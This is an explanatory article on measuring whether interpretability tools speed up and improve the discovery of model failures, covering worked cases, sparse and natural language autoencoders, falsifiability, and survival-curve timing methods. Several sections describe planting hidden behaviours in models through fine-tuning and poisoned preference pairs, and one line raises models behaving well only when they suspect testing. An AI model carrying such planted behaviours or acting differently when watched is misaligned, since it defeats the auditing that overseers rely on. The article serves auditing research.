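# Measuring whether interpretability tools help people find model failures: debugging time and hypothesis quality

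## Model failures, interpretability tools and hypotheses

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model behaves as it does. An interpretability tool presents a model's internals, or patterns in its behaviour, in a form a person can read. Debugging is one of the main reasons for building such tools. A model failure is a repeatable behaviour that the model's developers or users would want corrected. Before anyone can correct it, an investigator (a person or an AI agent) has to find out where it occurs and why. It takes testing to find out whether the tools make investigators faster or more often right. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) report mounting concern that much of the field's work has had little practical effect. They attribute this more to a lack of evaluation criteria than to a lack of methods.

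### A worked case

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a small error that Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, made when a user asked it to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contains a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 makes the range 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses to the same prompt. When an AI agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

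The wrong range is the symptom, and the trigger is the part of the input that causes it, here the pair of names. A hypothesis is a testable statement about where, when or why the model fails, for instance that Gemma treats `max` and `min` as the limits of the output because that is what the words usually mean, even when the arithmetic contradicts them. The test is an experiment that checks a prediction made from the hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues write each test in a fixed form that keeps these parts separate: a yes-or-no question defining the behaviour, its baseline rate (about 87%), the edit, and the prediction that the edit will change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. Here, the renaming changed the rate by 83 percentage points.

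That result is consistent with three hypotheses, since the error could come from `max`, from `min`, or from the two together. When only `max` was replaced, Gemma got the range right about 83% of the time, and when only `min` was replaced, about 93%, so the error mostly depends on having both names. It still appeared in about 57% of responses with the names `upper` and `lower`, and in about 20% with `range` and `offset`, which suggests that the effect grows with how strongly the names imply limits.

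The agent also tested other explanations. Without the animation code, the function still gave an error rate of about 93%, so the surrounding script does not cause the errors. Adding a comment that explained each parameter left the rate at about 73%. The third explanation was that Gemma detects the oddity but leaves the bug out of its answer to be polite. Explicitly asking it to look for bugs lowered the error rate to about 43%. The agent marked this explanation as refuted, which seems a little strong given that the edit halved the rate.

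The agent could do all of this by editing prompts and counting answers, without looking inside Gemma, and its hypothesis is only about the model's behaviour. An interpretability tool could still have helped by pointing to the parameter names before anyone thought of renaming them. Karvonen and colleagues think these tools matter most when no such edit can answer the question, for example whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

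### What an investigator may see

The simplest output of an interpretability tool is a highlighted input, with each word coloured according to how far it pushed the model towards its prediction. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, show how this can expose a planted failure, which experimenters train into a model on purpose so that they know in advance what the failure is. They removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a collection of film-review sentences, then trained a classifier on the remainder. On test sentences with that word, its performance fell to 47.5%, about chance, because it had learnt to treat "movie" as praise. The problem is easy to notice in highlighted sentences that contain the word, but under 3.3% of the sentences do, and the highlights on the others don't reveal the problem.

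So an investigator also needs to know where to look. Error slices, groups of inputs on which a model makes unusually many mistakes, are meant to help with that. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that does poorly at recognising toxic comments about one demographic group. An overall score can hide such a gap, and *BehaviorBox* (2025) adds that people seldom know in advance which groups matter, which is why researchers want to find them automatically. To be useful to an engineer, a slice must contain inputs that share attributes a person can recognise, a requirement that *HiBug2* (2025) makes explicit for images. A slice locates a failure but doesn't explain it. Many slice-finding methods add an explanation, but Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, warn that it typically has no connection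 to the model's own inference process and may be inaccurate.

Other tools read activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes between the words it receives and the words it produces (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few active units, called features, and to rebuild the original from them. An SAE typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026). It is trained only to rebuild activations, and Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that features nobody could interpret would meet this objective equally well.

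Features are given labels afterwards to describe what they mean. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out a procedure in which a language model reads a sample of texts that activate a feature and writes a description of perhaps 10 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then uses the description alone to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is the label's score. A label can score well by describing something that merely accompanies the feature, and then fail on a different kind of text. There is no list of true feature meanings to check it against. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) relays the advice to treat machine-written labels as hypotheses about what a feature represents, so an investigator who uses labels to infer the cause of a failure is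 basing one hypothesis on others. A single query can also return many labels, up to 480 in the set-up of Karvonen and colleagues, which returned the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions in a text.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do without the stock of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short passages of English; the other, the reconstructor, turns the English back into an activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*, and the usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

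FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (mean of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A value of 0 means recovery is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 means recovery is perfect. The NLAs the team evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. A related tool, the activation oracle, takes the activations and a question from the investigator and returns an answer.

### From output to repair

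The use of all these outputs in debugging follows one chain:

tool output → hypothesis → confirmed failure → repair

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions referred to a user whose first language was "really" Russian before the first plausible cue, the word "vodka", had appeared. Unlike Gemma's parameter names, which were in the prompt for anyone to test, these references came too early for any cue to explain them. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with their responses left in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. The repair would be to correct or remove those pairs.

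This is a good case for the tool, but it cannot show that the tool was necessary. Karvonen and colleagues later described the same behaviour to two older Claude models, without giving its cause, and asked for five hypotheses. One model included the malformed data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten.

Each kind of measurement tests a different part of the chain. Time to discovery runs from the start of an investigation to the first correct hypothesis, so it includes the step from output to hypothesis and any checking along the way. Idahl and colleagues call this the efficiency of an explanation, as opposed to its effectiveness. They criticize earlier evaluations for mostly ignoring it by showing people only examples that contained the bug.

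Correctness concerns the next link and is measured by comparing the hypothesis with the ground truth, the independently established fact about the failure. Predictive usefulness tests the same link by measuring how much knowing the hypothesis improves someone's predictions about the model. For example, a person who knows about Gemma's trouble with names should predict that `upper` and `lower` will leave much of the error in place. This measure is practical because it requires knowing only what happened after the edit, not the true cause. In ratings, a reader scores the hypothesis itself for qualities such as clarity or plausibility, but a clear and plausible hypothesis may still be false.

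The natural way to measure a repair is to compare the model's performance before and after the fix. Idahl and colleagues list experiments of this kind, in which users suggest which input features to remove and researchers retrain the model. In another experiment they list, people see explanations for two models and choose the model they prefer, and they succeed if they choose the one without the bug. A participant could succeed without being able to say what the bug was, so a good score is weak evidence about the quality of their hypotheses.

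Much of this work involves reading more text than people have time for, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades hypotheses or sorts responses according to a written question or scoring guide. One such judge produced the count of 26 in 30 for Gemma by answering the same yes-or-no question about every response. Another scored from 1 to 10 how well the experiments supported the explanation, and Karvonen and colleagues kept only investigations that scored at least 8 for their evaluation data.

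### Why a readable output may not help

An interpretability tool's output is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computes, and readable if a person can follow it. Neither property guarantees the other, and an output with both may still not help an investigator.

A readable description of an activation can be wrong about what the activation does, even when the activation can be reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than specific details, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens. The team advises reading for themes and confirming findings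 by other methods. More training does not reliably solve the problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also increases unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that training improved performance on all their auditing tasks at first, but that extended training can lower it on some.

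A description can also mislead. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a user asked about the goals of Twitch streamers without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", the name of a well-known streamer. Gemma had copied the name from its only occurrence in the prompt, where it was the default value for an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions at that point were about generating examples of famous streamers. An AI agent estimated the probability that changing the default would change the behaviour, giving 0.56 from the conversation alone and 0.32 with the descriptions. Changing the default did remove the behaviour. The researchers picked this single case as an illustration, and they show others in which the descriptions corrected a wrong guess.

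The more common problem seems to be that the output omits the causal link the investigator needs, leaving them to infer it. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but an LLM judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 claims in which the causal link was real.

### The demand for falsifiability

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) require a claim used for debugging to be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) had made a similar demand in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, which objected that the field relied too heavily on intuition and used highlighted inputs and the study of single neurons as case studies. "Gemma is confused by this code" is the kind of claim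 they objected to, because no edit to the prompt would count against it. The hypothesis about parameter names could have been proved wrong when the agent renamed them.

Lee and colleagues say that claims about a model's internals need a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many proposed features fall short because intervening on one often changes several behaviours at once, or works on some inputs and fails on similar ones. Different features may also appear to drive the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers had identified on chat-formatted text but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. In a summary of four families of methods, they rate concept bottleneck models (which route every prediction through concepts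 defined by experts) as falsifiable, attention maps as not falsifiable, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as "maybe".

Their toy example shows that, to distinguish between hypotheses, a test must use a case where they predict different results. Suppose that in a translation model's training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and that a neuron is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The neuron may represent "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or just "male", in which case its activity is not a sign of bias. More examples that fit this pattern cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but a sentence about a man who is not a doctor could, much as replacing `max` and `min` one at a time did for Gemma.

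Falsifiability is a minimum requirement, as Lee and colleagues say, because a falsifiable hypothesis may be false, or true but no help in fixing the failure. The requirement also applies more to the hypothesis than to the tool. Leavitt and Morcos encourage researchers to start from intuition, as long as they then state something testable. The vague references to a "Russian" user in the NLA descriptions were useful enough once somebody had turned them into a claim about training data.

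## What counts as finding a failure

In an experiment, an investigator has found a failure once they state a hypothesis that meets a criterion the experimenters set beforehand. They have to state the hypothesis so that it can be checked. The experimenters have to set the criterion first because people who already know the answer tend to recognise it in any description that roughly matches. The criterion specifies how much of the failure the hypothesis must name and what evidence will show that it is right.

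### Symptom, trigger and cause

In the Gemma case, an investigator could report only the symptom (the wrong range) or also name the trigger (the pair of parameter names). The cause is harder to define, because it could mean a step in the model's computation or the training data that produced the habit. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that an edited prompt can test, which excludes both kinds of cause. The agent that renamed the parameters met that standard, while the researchers who traced Claude's Russian replies to half-translated training data were working to a stricter one that included the cause.

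A tool's measured benefit can depend heavily on the standard for success, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows. The study used 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a small specialised data set, to give each an unusual behaviour. An AI agent had to work out what the extra training had been for, and a second language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, naming the topic earned a 2, and higher grades required particular facts, such as the advice to bake at 450 degrees. With the team's tool and five questions to the models, the agent averaged at least 2 on 91% of the models and at least 4 on 30%. Without the tool, but with 50 questions, an agent reached those averages on 39% and 1%. The tool therefore more than doubled the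 success rate when the standard was a 2 and multiplied it by thirty when the standard was a 4, but the gap shrank from 52 percentage points to 29.

Giving the investigator part of the answer also changes the result. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted a habit of mentioning submarines (the symptom) whenever the conversation turns to military matters (the trigger). They ran general prompts through twelve models, some with this habit and some with a preference for Italian food, and counted the SAE features whose labels related to the trigger or the symptom. Only one model stood out from the noise. When they used military prompts and counted only features about submarines, all five submarine models stood out. An experiment that gives investigators the trigger therefore makes their job easier and doesn't test whether they can find the trigger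 themselves.

### Three ways to know the answer

Experimenters who plant a failure know its symptom, its trigger and the training data behind it, so they can hold an investigator to any of these. Natural failures come with no answer sheet, but experimenters can still check a hypothesis about where a model does badly by collecting fresh examples that fit it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, do this for a model that detects objects in photographs. If *D* is the set of all images containing a given object, and Φ is the set of those that also match the hypothesis, then

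Gap(*f*, Φ) = (accuracy of model *f* on *D*) − (accuracy of *f* on Φ)

and the hypothesis is correct if the gap exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 0.2, "the model misses stop signs in snow" is correct if accuracy on snowy stop signs is more than 20 percentage points below accuracy on stop signs in general.

Nobody has labelled every image for snow, so Johnson and colleagues ranked the images by how closely they matched the wording of the hypothesis, looked through the best matches, and kept up to 40 that fitted. With 40 images, chance can easily move the measured accuracy by eight points, so a hypothesis near the threshold could fall on either side of it. Confirming a gap also doesn't establish its cause. Snowy photographs may also be dark, and the model may be failing because of the darkness.

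A counterfactual edit deals with that problem by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change is at most 15, and they discard everything in between. The wide margin makes sense because they estimate each rate from 30 responses, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to about 13 points. A measured change of 15 points could therefore be noise, but a change of 50 almost certainly isn't.

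Under these rules, the claim that Gemma's error depends on the parameter names counts as true (a change of 83 points), and the claim that an explanatory comment would prevent it counts as false (about 14 points). Asking Gemma to look for bugs changed the rate by about 44 points, so the explanation that the agent marked as refuted would count as neither true nor false. The team also used LLM judges to remove edits that changed several things at once and behaviours that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna. This leaves cleaner cases than an engineer would usually meet and restricts the method to causes that somebody can change by editing a prompt.

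### The argument for planting failures

Tests of interpretability tools commonly use planted failures all the same. Researchers call a model that carries one a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice of biology. The argument for using them has three premises:

1. Scoring an investigator requires a known answer.
2. Planting a failure supplies one.
3. A tool that helps investigators find planted failures will help them find natural ones.

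Few people argue for the last of these. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, describe it as an implicit assumption of the practice.

Evaluators need a known answer to score an investigator who reports nothing, because they can count an hour without a report as a miss only if they know there was a failure to find. When an investigator does report a hypothesis, fresh examples or counterfactual edits can confirm it, even if nobody had it in mind beforehand.

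Planting a behaviour supplies an answer, but the model may not match it well. In the Italian-food models of Szablewski and colleagues, the preference appears in only 9% to 15% of answers to food-related prompts, compared with about 3% before training. One of their two base models already mentioned submarines in about a fifth of its answers to military prompts before it was trained to do so. A model may also learn to produce the planted behaviour everywhere, so Wang and colleagues recommend also measuring its rate on prompts without the trigger. Training can also damage unrelated abilities. Wang and colleagues show two models that act equally often on the same planted beliefs about cakes, but one of them gets stuck repeating itself in ordinary conversation.

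### Do the results carry over to natural failures?

The main reason for doubt is that planting a failure can leave marks that natural failures lack. Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the planted behaviour, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated the average difference into words, 20% to 80% of the words at the most revealing position were related to the training topic, depending on the model. When they added the difference to a model's activations while it was writing, the model produced text that resembled its fine-tuning data. So a tool can reveal a planted failure even when the model is reading unrelated text and nothing is going wrong.

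Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that carried the difference and replaced it with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions on ordinary text got better in two of them. The result for the third was ambiguous because its activations had drifted so far that almost any replacement did damage. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

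A tool that depends on such traces will find few of them when a failure arose in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted secret word shows up in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt, so an investigator can flag whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural failure, they say, tends to be an ordinary feature of the prompt, like Gemma's parameter names. They report no uplift on natural behaviours from kinds of tool that had helped with planted ones.

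One remedy is to mix unrelated texts into the training data. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten about the false facts, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent no longer averaged above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, one of them much less well.

### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much a tool's score depends on how experimenters plant the behaviour. They built 61 small models (about a billion parameters each) with three harmless behaviours: the submarine habit, the preference for Italian food, and eight false beliefs about cakes. They used seven training techniques. Three further train a finished model on sample conversations, on documents that refer to the behaviour, or on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). Three more repeat these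 with unrelated data mixed in. The seventh places altered pairs in the model's original DPO training, where they make up less than 2.5% of about 378,000 pairs, and is meant to resemble how a failure might arise naturally.

A model that shows a behaviour more often is easier to catch, so the team adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates, mostly within six percentage points. They then measured in four ways how readable the behaviour was:

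- An activation oracle described the activations, an LLM investigator guessed the behaviour from the descriptions, and the score was the share of correct guesses.
- The investigator compared the model's normal writing with its writing when the team added the activation difference, and a judge graded the resulting hypothesis from 1 to 5.
- The logit lens, which translates activations directly into likely next words, gave the share of probability that fell on words related to the behaviour.
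- The Jacobian lens gave the same share after a correction for how activations change from one layer of the model to the next.

On the logit-lens measure at the last layer, the submarine model made with the more natural technique scored 0.034. The one trained on undiluted sample conversations scored 0.687, about twenty times as much, although the two models mention submarines at similar rates (80.5% and 75.2% of their answers to military prompts). One layer earlier, the model trained on conversations had the lowest score of the five submarine models compared.

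No technique was consistently the easiest to read, and the ranking depended on the behaviour, the measure and the base model. The more natural technique was usually the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and with the added activation difference. Models that had learnt a behaviour only by imitating another planted model's outputs were also hard to read, with activation oracles averaging 16.3% accuracy on them and 41.1% on the models trained directly. Retraining with the data in a different order made little difference, so the variation in results is probably not random, though the team could check this only for the cake models.

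Dilution, the remedy that had worked for Minder and colleagues, gave inconsistent results here. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two, and left it about the same in four. The better scores also generally depended on having an untouched copy of the model for comparison, which may not exist for a natural failure.

A score from one model with a planted behaviour therefore mostly reflects that model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways and reporting how often each model shows its planted behaviour. Their models are tiny and the behaviours benign, so nobody knows whether the spread is as wide in the models people want to debug.

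### Making planted failures more realistic

Wang and colleagues try to explain some of this variation by how similar each model remains to the original after the planting. They compare the two models' general knowledge and conversation quality, and test whether an LLM judge can tell their written reasoning apart and whether the activation differences reveal the training topic. In 19 of the Lottery models, the logit lens tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversation quality (0.61).

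In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the side effects of planting a failure make it easier to read, which makes the tool look better than it is, whereas here damage goes with a failure that is harder to read. Damage can also distort a comparison by making the investigation harder for people who have no tool. Wang and colleagues re-examined one set of models that had been trained to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by answering only yes or no. These models give no reasons when asked, so investigators can't use the simplest method, which is to ask the model why it made a decision.

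The relationship between a model's performance and how visible its planted failure is doesn't always run in the same direction. Wang and colleagues planted biases in medical models, such as lower doses for Asian patients, and measured how many of the words produced by the Jacobian lens related to the bias. Among models with the racial bias, the lens produced more bias-related words for those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it produced fewer for those that were better at conversation (−0.40). There is therefore no standard amount by which to discount results from planted failures, and poor results on a damaged model aren't good evidence against a tool.

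They make three recommendations. The first is to plant with DPO instead of training directly on target answers: on a scale where the original model scores 1, the DPO models' medical accuracy was 0.10 to 0.17 higher. They also advise against mixing in chat data as a matter of routine. It made the written reasoning easier to tell from the original's in all six comparisons, and the activations of the undiluted medical models revealed almost nothing that needed hiding. Finally, they suggest blending the trained model's weights with the original's:

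*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*<sub>original</sub> + *q* *W*<sub>planted</sub>

In the example of a model biased by patients' age, the bias appeared about as often at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, but at 0.6 and below it was too rare to count as planted. As *q* fell, the model's medical accuracy rose from 82% towards 97% of the original model's.

Wang and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational. They have not shown that making a model more like its original changes what a tool reveals, and they warn that people who optimise for these measures may get good scores without more realism. Resembling the original model is also different from resembling a model that failed naturally. A blended model could be identical to its original in everything but one bias, and that bias would still have come from a training set built to produce it. Hiding altered pairs in the original training addresses this second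 problem, so the two approaches should probably be used together.

The third premise has little support as a general rule. A direct test would rank tools by how much they help with planted failures, rank them again on natural ones, and check whether the rankings agree, but none of these studies does that. Planted failures are still worth using alongside natural ones because they are the only failures for which experimenters can count misses with confidence.

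### Hard cases

An investigator examining the damaged cake model might correctly report that it repeats itself in ordinary conversation. A developer would want to know this, but a grader whose answer sheet covers only cakes would have to give the report the lowest mark. Johnson and colleagues make a similar objection to benchmarks that compare a tool's output with a list of known weak groups, because the list is never complete and a tool gets credit only for finding what somebody had already annotated. The fairest approach is to test the unexpected hypothesis separately, on fresh examples or with an edit, and record it as a discovery if it passes. It shouldn't count as finding the planted failure, which the investigator still missed.

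Partly right hypotheses are more common, and graded scales can score them too highly. In Minder and colleagues' study, one agent concluded that a cake model had been trained for technical culinary instruction, with an emphasis on scientific cooking terms. It got 3 out of 5, although the part of its answer quoted in the paper wouldn't tell an engineer that the recipes are wrong. Szablewski and colleagues score the activation-oracle guesses by averaging the verdicts of two judges, one that accepts the right topic and one that checks the details. An accuracy of 50% could then mean that half the guesses were right in every detail, or that all of them had the right topic and none had the details.

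A partly correct hypothesis can also pass a counterfactual edit test. Replacing `max` alone cut Gemma's error rate by about 70 points and replacing `min` alone cut it by about 80, so an investigator who blamed only `max` and one who blamed only `min` would both pass the 50-point test. Requiring a second prediction would catch them. If `max` alone were to blame, the errors should have persisted when `min` was replaced, but that edit eliminated most of them.

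A correct hypothesis reached by luck still counts as a discovery, but it isn't evidence that the tool helped. To estimate how often guesses match by chance, Szablewski and colleagues scored guesses about one planted behaviour against the answer for another. For activation oracles, their upper estimates of the chance match rate were between 2.7% and 6.4% at one layer and zero at the other.

Informed guessing is a bigger problem than blind luck. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour in the other three published case studies of natural language autoencoders, as it could for the Russian replies. In one of them, a model had memorised a problem with the wrong solution, so it kept giving that answer even though its own reasoning contradicted it. Someone who knows how these models learn could reasonably guess memorisation first.

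*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in tests of AI systems that look for patterns in ecological data. It reversed five well-known relationships in the data tables, so a system had to examine the data to get them right, because textbook knowledge would give the wrong answer. A planted failure can work the same way. For example, the cake models recommend moving a cake straight from the oven to the freezer, which nobody would guess from general experience of how language models fail. Experimenters can't design a natural failure this way, so they have to measure how often investigators without the tool arrive at the same hypothesis.

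## Measuring the time to discovery

Once experimenters have decided what counts as a correct hypothesis, they can measure how long an investigator takes to reach one. The result depends a good deal on when they start and stop timing, and even more on how they account for investigators who never find the failure.

### Starting and stopping the clock

An investigator who already knows that Gemma misstates the range of `randomNum` is much closer to the answer than one who knows only that something is wrong with Gemma. Experimenters can start the clock at either point, as long as they use the same one for everyone and report which they chose. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, chose the later start when they timed students looking for faults in ordinary software. The students first reproduced the failure, then noted their starting time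 when they began to look at the code. Their times therefore leave out the work of noticing a failure, which error slices are meant to shorten.

Studies usually exclude the time spent learning the tool. *SkillLens* (Yan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for diagnosing faults in "skills", the packages of instructions that an AI agent reuses from task to task. All participants had about 15 minutes of tutorial and practice on other material, and timing began when the researcher opened the real task. This shows how much the tool helps a newly trained user, but an engineer also has to recover the time spent on training. If a tool takes three hours to learn and saves ten minutes per failure, its user breaks even at the eighteenth failure.

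The time to discovery includes the tool's running time if the investigator has to wait for it. It makes more sense to report the time spent preparing the tool for a particular model separately, for example by training a sparse autoencoder, because many investigations can use the same preparation. Waiting time is hard to measure because people do other things in the meantime. When METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed programmers who use AI agents, some of them worked on an unrelated task while the agent ran and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Recording both the elapsed time and the time a person spends working avoids this ambiguity.

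The clock for time to discovery should stop at the first correct hypothesis, but experimenters often stop it at a different event. Yan and colleagues stopped it when a participant had revised a skill, run it again and submitted a decision to keep or reject the revision, even if the reasoning was unsound. Two coders graded the evidence separately. At least two of the nine people who finished with the system, and at least three of the nine who finished without it, got less than full marks. Their times measure how long they took to finish, which may be shorter than the time to a correct diagnosis.

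Stopping the clock at a repair causes a different problem, because people can remove a symptom without correcting the fault. One of Parnin and Orso's faults made a square block in the game Tetris rise when the player rotated it, because the program had the wrong number of orientations for that shape. Quite a few students, all working without the tool, left the error in place and changed the rotation code to work around it. If the clock had stopped when the symptom disappeared, these students would have counted as successes and the tool would have looked worse.

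So the times to the first guess, the first correct hypothesis and the repair are worth recording separately. Suppose that someone investigating Gemma wrongly blames the length of the script after 5 minutes, correctly blames the two parameter names after 30, and has a working repair after 90. A tool that cuts the 5 minutes to 2 may only make people guess sooner. A tool that cuts the 30 minutes shortens the time to discovery. The last hour depends on much besides the diagnosis, such as how easily the investigator can retrain the model.

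Wrong answers also need a penalty. Otherwise, the quickest strategy is to submit every idea until one is right. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), an experiment on programming error messages with 103 participants, allowed three attempts at each repair and recorded which attempt succeeded. Another option is to add the time a colleague would waste checking each false report. At 15 minutes per false report, someone who submits two wrong hypotheses and then the right one after 50 minutes gets a time of 80 minutes. Telling people that an answer is wrong also gives them a clue, so the simplest approach is to have them write down each hypothesis and its time as they work, and to grade everything afterwards.

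### Investigations that end without a discovery

Most experiments have a time limit, and some people reach it without finding the failure. Their times are censored, meaning that the experimenters know the discovery would have taken more than, say, 120 minutes, but not how much more. Studies often leave these people out of the average. Yan and colleagues did, and *Beyond the Traceback* defines the time to a fix only for people who succeeded, though it also reports the success rate.

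Leaving out the people who don't find the failure can reverse a result. In an invented experiment, each arm has ten people and a limit of 120 minutes. With the tool, six people find the failure, after 20, 35, 50, 60, 80 and 100 minutes. Without it, four people find it, after 30, 45, 55 and 70 minutes. The successes average 57.5 minutes with the tool and 50 without, so the tool looks slower even though two more people succeeded with it. If the two slowest people with the tool would have failed without it, the tool looks slower because it helped them succeed.

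The survival curve *S*(*t*) keeps everyone in the calculation. It gives the share of investigators who have not found the failure after *t* minutes, so it starts at 1 and drops with each discovery. In the example, *S*(60) is 0.6 with the tool and 0.7 without, and *S*(120) is 0.4 and 0.6. The area under the curve up to a time limit *L* is the restricted mean:

restricted mean = average of min(*T*, *L*) = ∫₀ᴸ *S*(*t*) d*t*

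Here *T* is a person's time to discovery, and anyone who has not succeeded by the limit counts as *L*. For the two arms this gives:

with the tool: (20 + 35 + 50 + 60 + 80 + 100 + 4 × 120) / 10 = 82.5 minutes

without it: (30 + 45 + 55 + 70 + 6 × 120) / 10 = 92 minutes

The tool now looks faster by 9.5 minutes.

| Measure | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Found the failure within 120 minutes | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
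| Average over successes only | 57.5 min | 50 min |
| Time by which half had found it | 80 min | not reached |
| Restricted mean, *L* = 120 | 82.5 min | 92 min |
| Restricted mean, *L* = 60 | 52.5 min | 55 min |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the limit. With *L* = 60 the tool's advantage is only 2.5 minutes, because most of the extra discoveries made with it come after the first hour. Experimenters should therefore fix *L* before they see any results. They should also report the success rate alongside the restricted mean, which can understate search time because it counts a search that might never have succeeded as 120 minutes.

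Even a difference of 9.5 minutes is poor evidence that this tool works, because times vary so much between people that the difference has a standard error of about 17 minutes. A study would need roughly 250 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 9.5-minute difference. Real data can be just as noisy. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), the average time people took to check a piece of reasoning ranged from 57.9 to 64.7 seconds across four interfaces, while the standard deviation within each was 36 to 41 seconds.

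If someone leaves before the limit, say after 40 minutes, for reasons unrelated to the task, the Kaplan–Meier method counts them as still looking until they leave and then drops them. At each discovery, it multiplies the curve by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of people who succeed at that moment and *n* is the number who were still looking. Suppose one of the four people who never found the failure with the tool had left at 40 minutes. The discovery at 50 minutes would then be one success among seven people instead of eight, and the curve would fall from 0.8 to about 0.69 instead of 0.7.

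Censoring people's times when they leave works only if they had the same chance of finding the failure as those who stay. Someone who gives up probably had a lower chance, and should be counted as still looking until the time limit. Otherwise, giving up early can look like finding the failure quickly. In *VERA* (2026), a test of a dashboard for checking language-model deployments against the EU's AI Act, one of the ten participants gave up on the questions, and that person's recorded times show how soon they did so.

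Correcting for people who do not finish makes little difference when there are few of them. In Yan and colleagues' study, one person in each arm did not finish within the 40-minute limit. The finishers averaged 24.7 minutes with the system and 32.2 without it. Counting the two who did not finish at 40 minutes each raises the averages to 26.2 and 33.0.

### Crossover designs

Some people debug much faster than others, and with ten people per arm a few quick ones can decide the result. In a crossover design, each person works once with the tool and once without it, so individual skill affects both conditions. Since nobody can discover the same failure twice, the two sessions need different failures, one of which may be harder. The usual solution is to have half the participants use the tool on one failure and half on the other.

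In their main experiment, Parnin and Orso gave 24 students two faults to debug, with 30 minutes for each. One was in Tetris (about 2,400 lines of code) and the other was in NanoXML, a library for reading XML files (about 4,400 lines). The tool compared the lines of code that ran in failing and passing tests, then ranked the lines by how suspicious they were. Group A used it for Tetris and group B for NanoXML.

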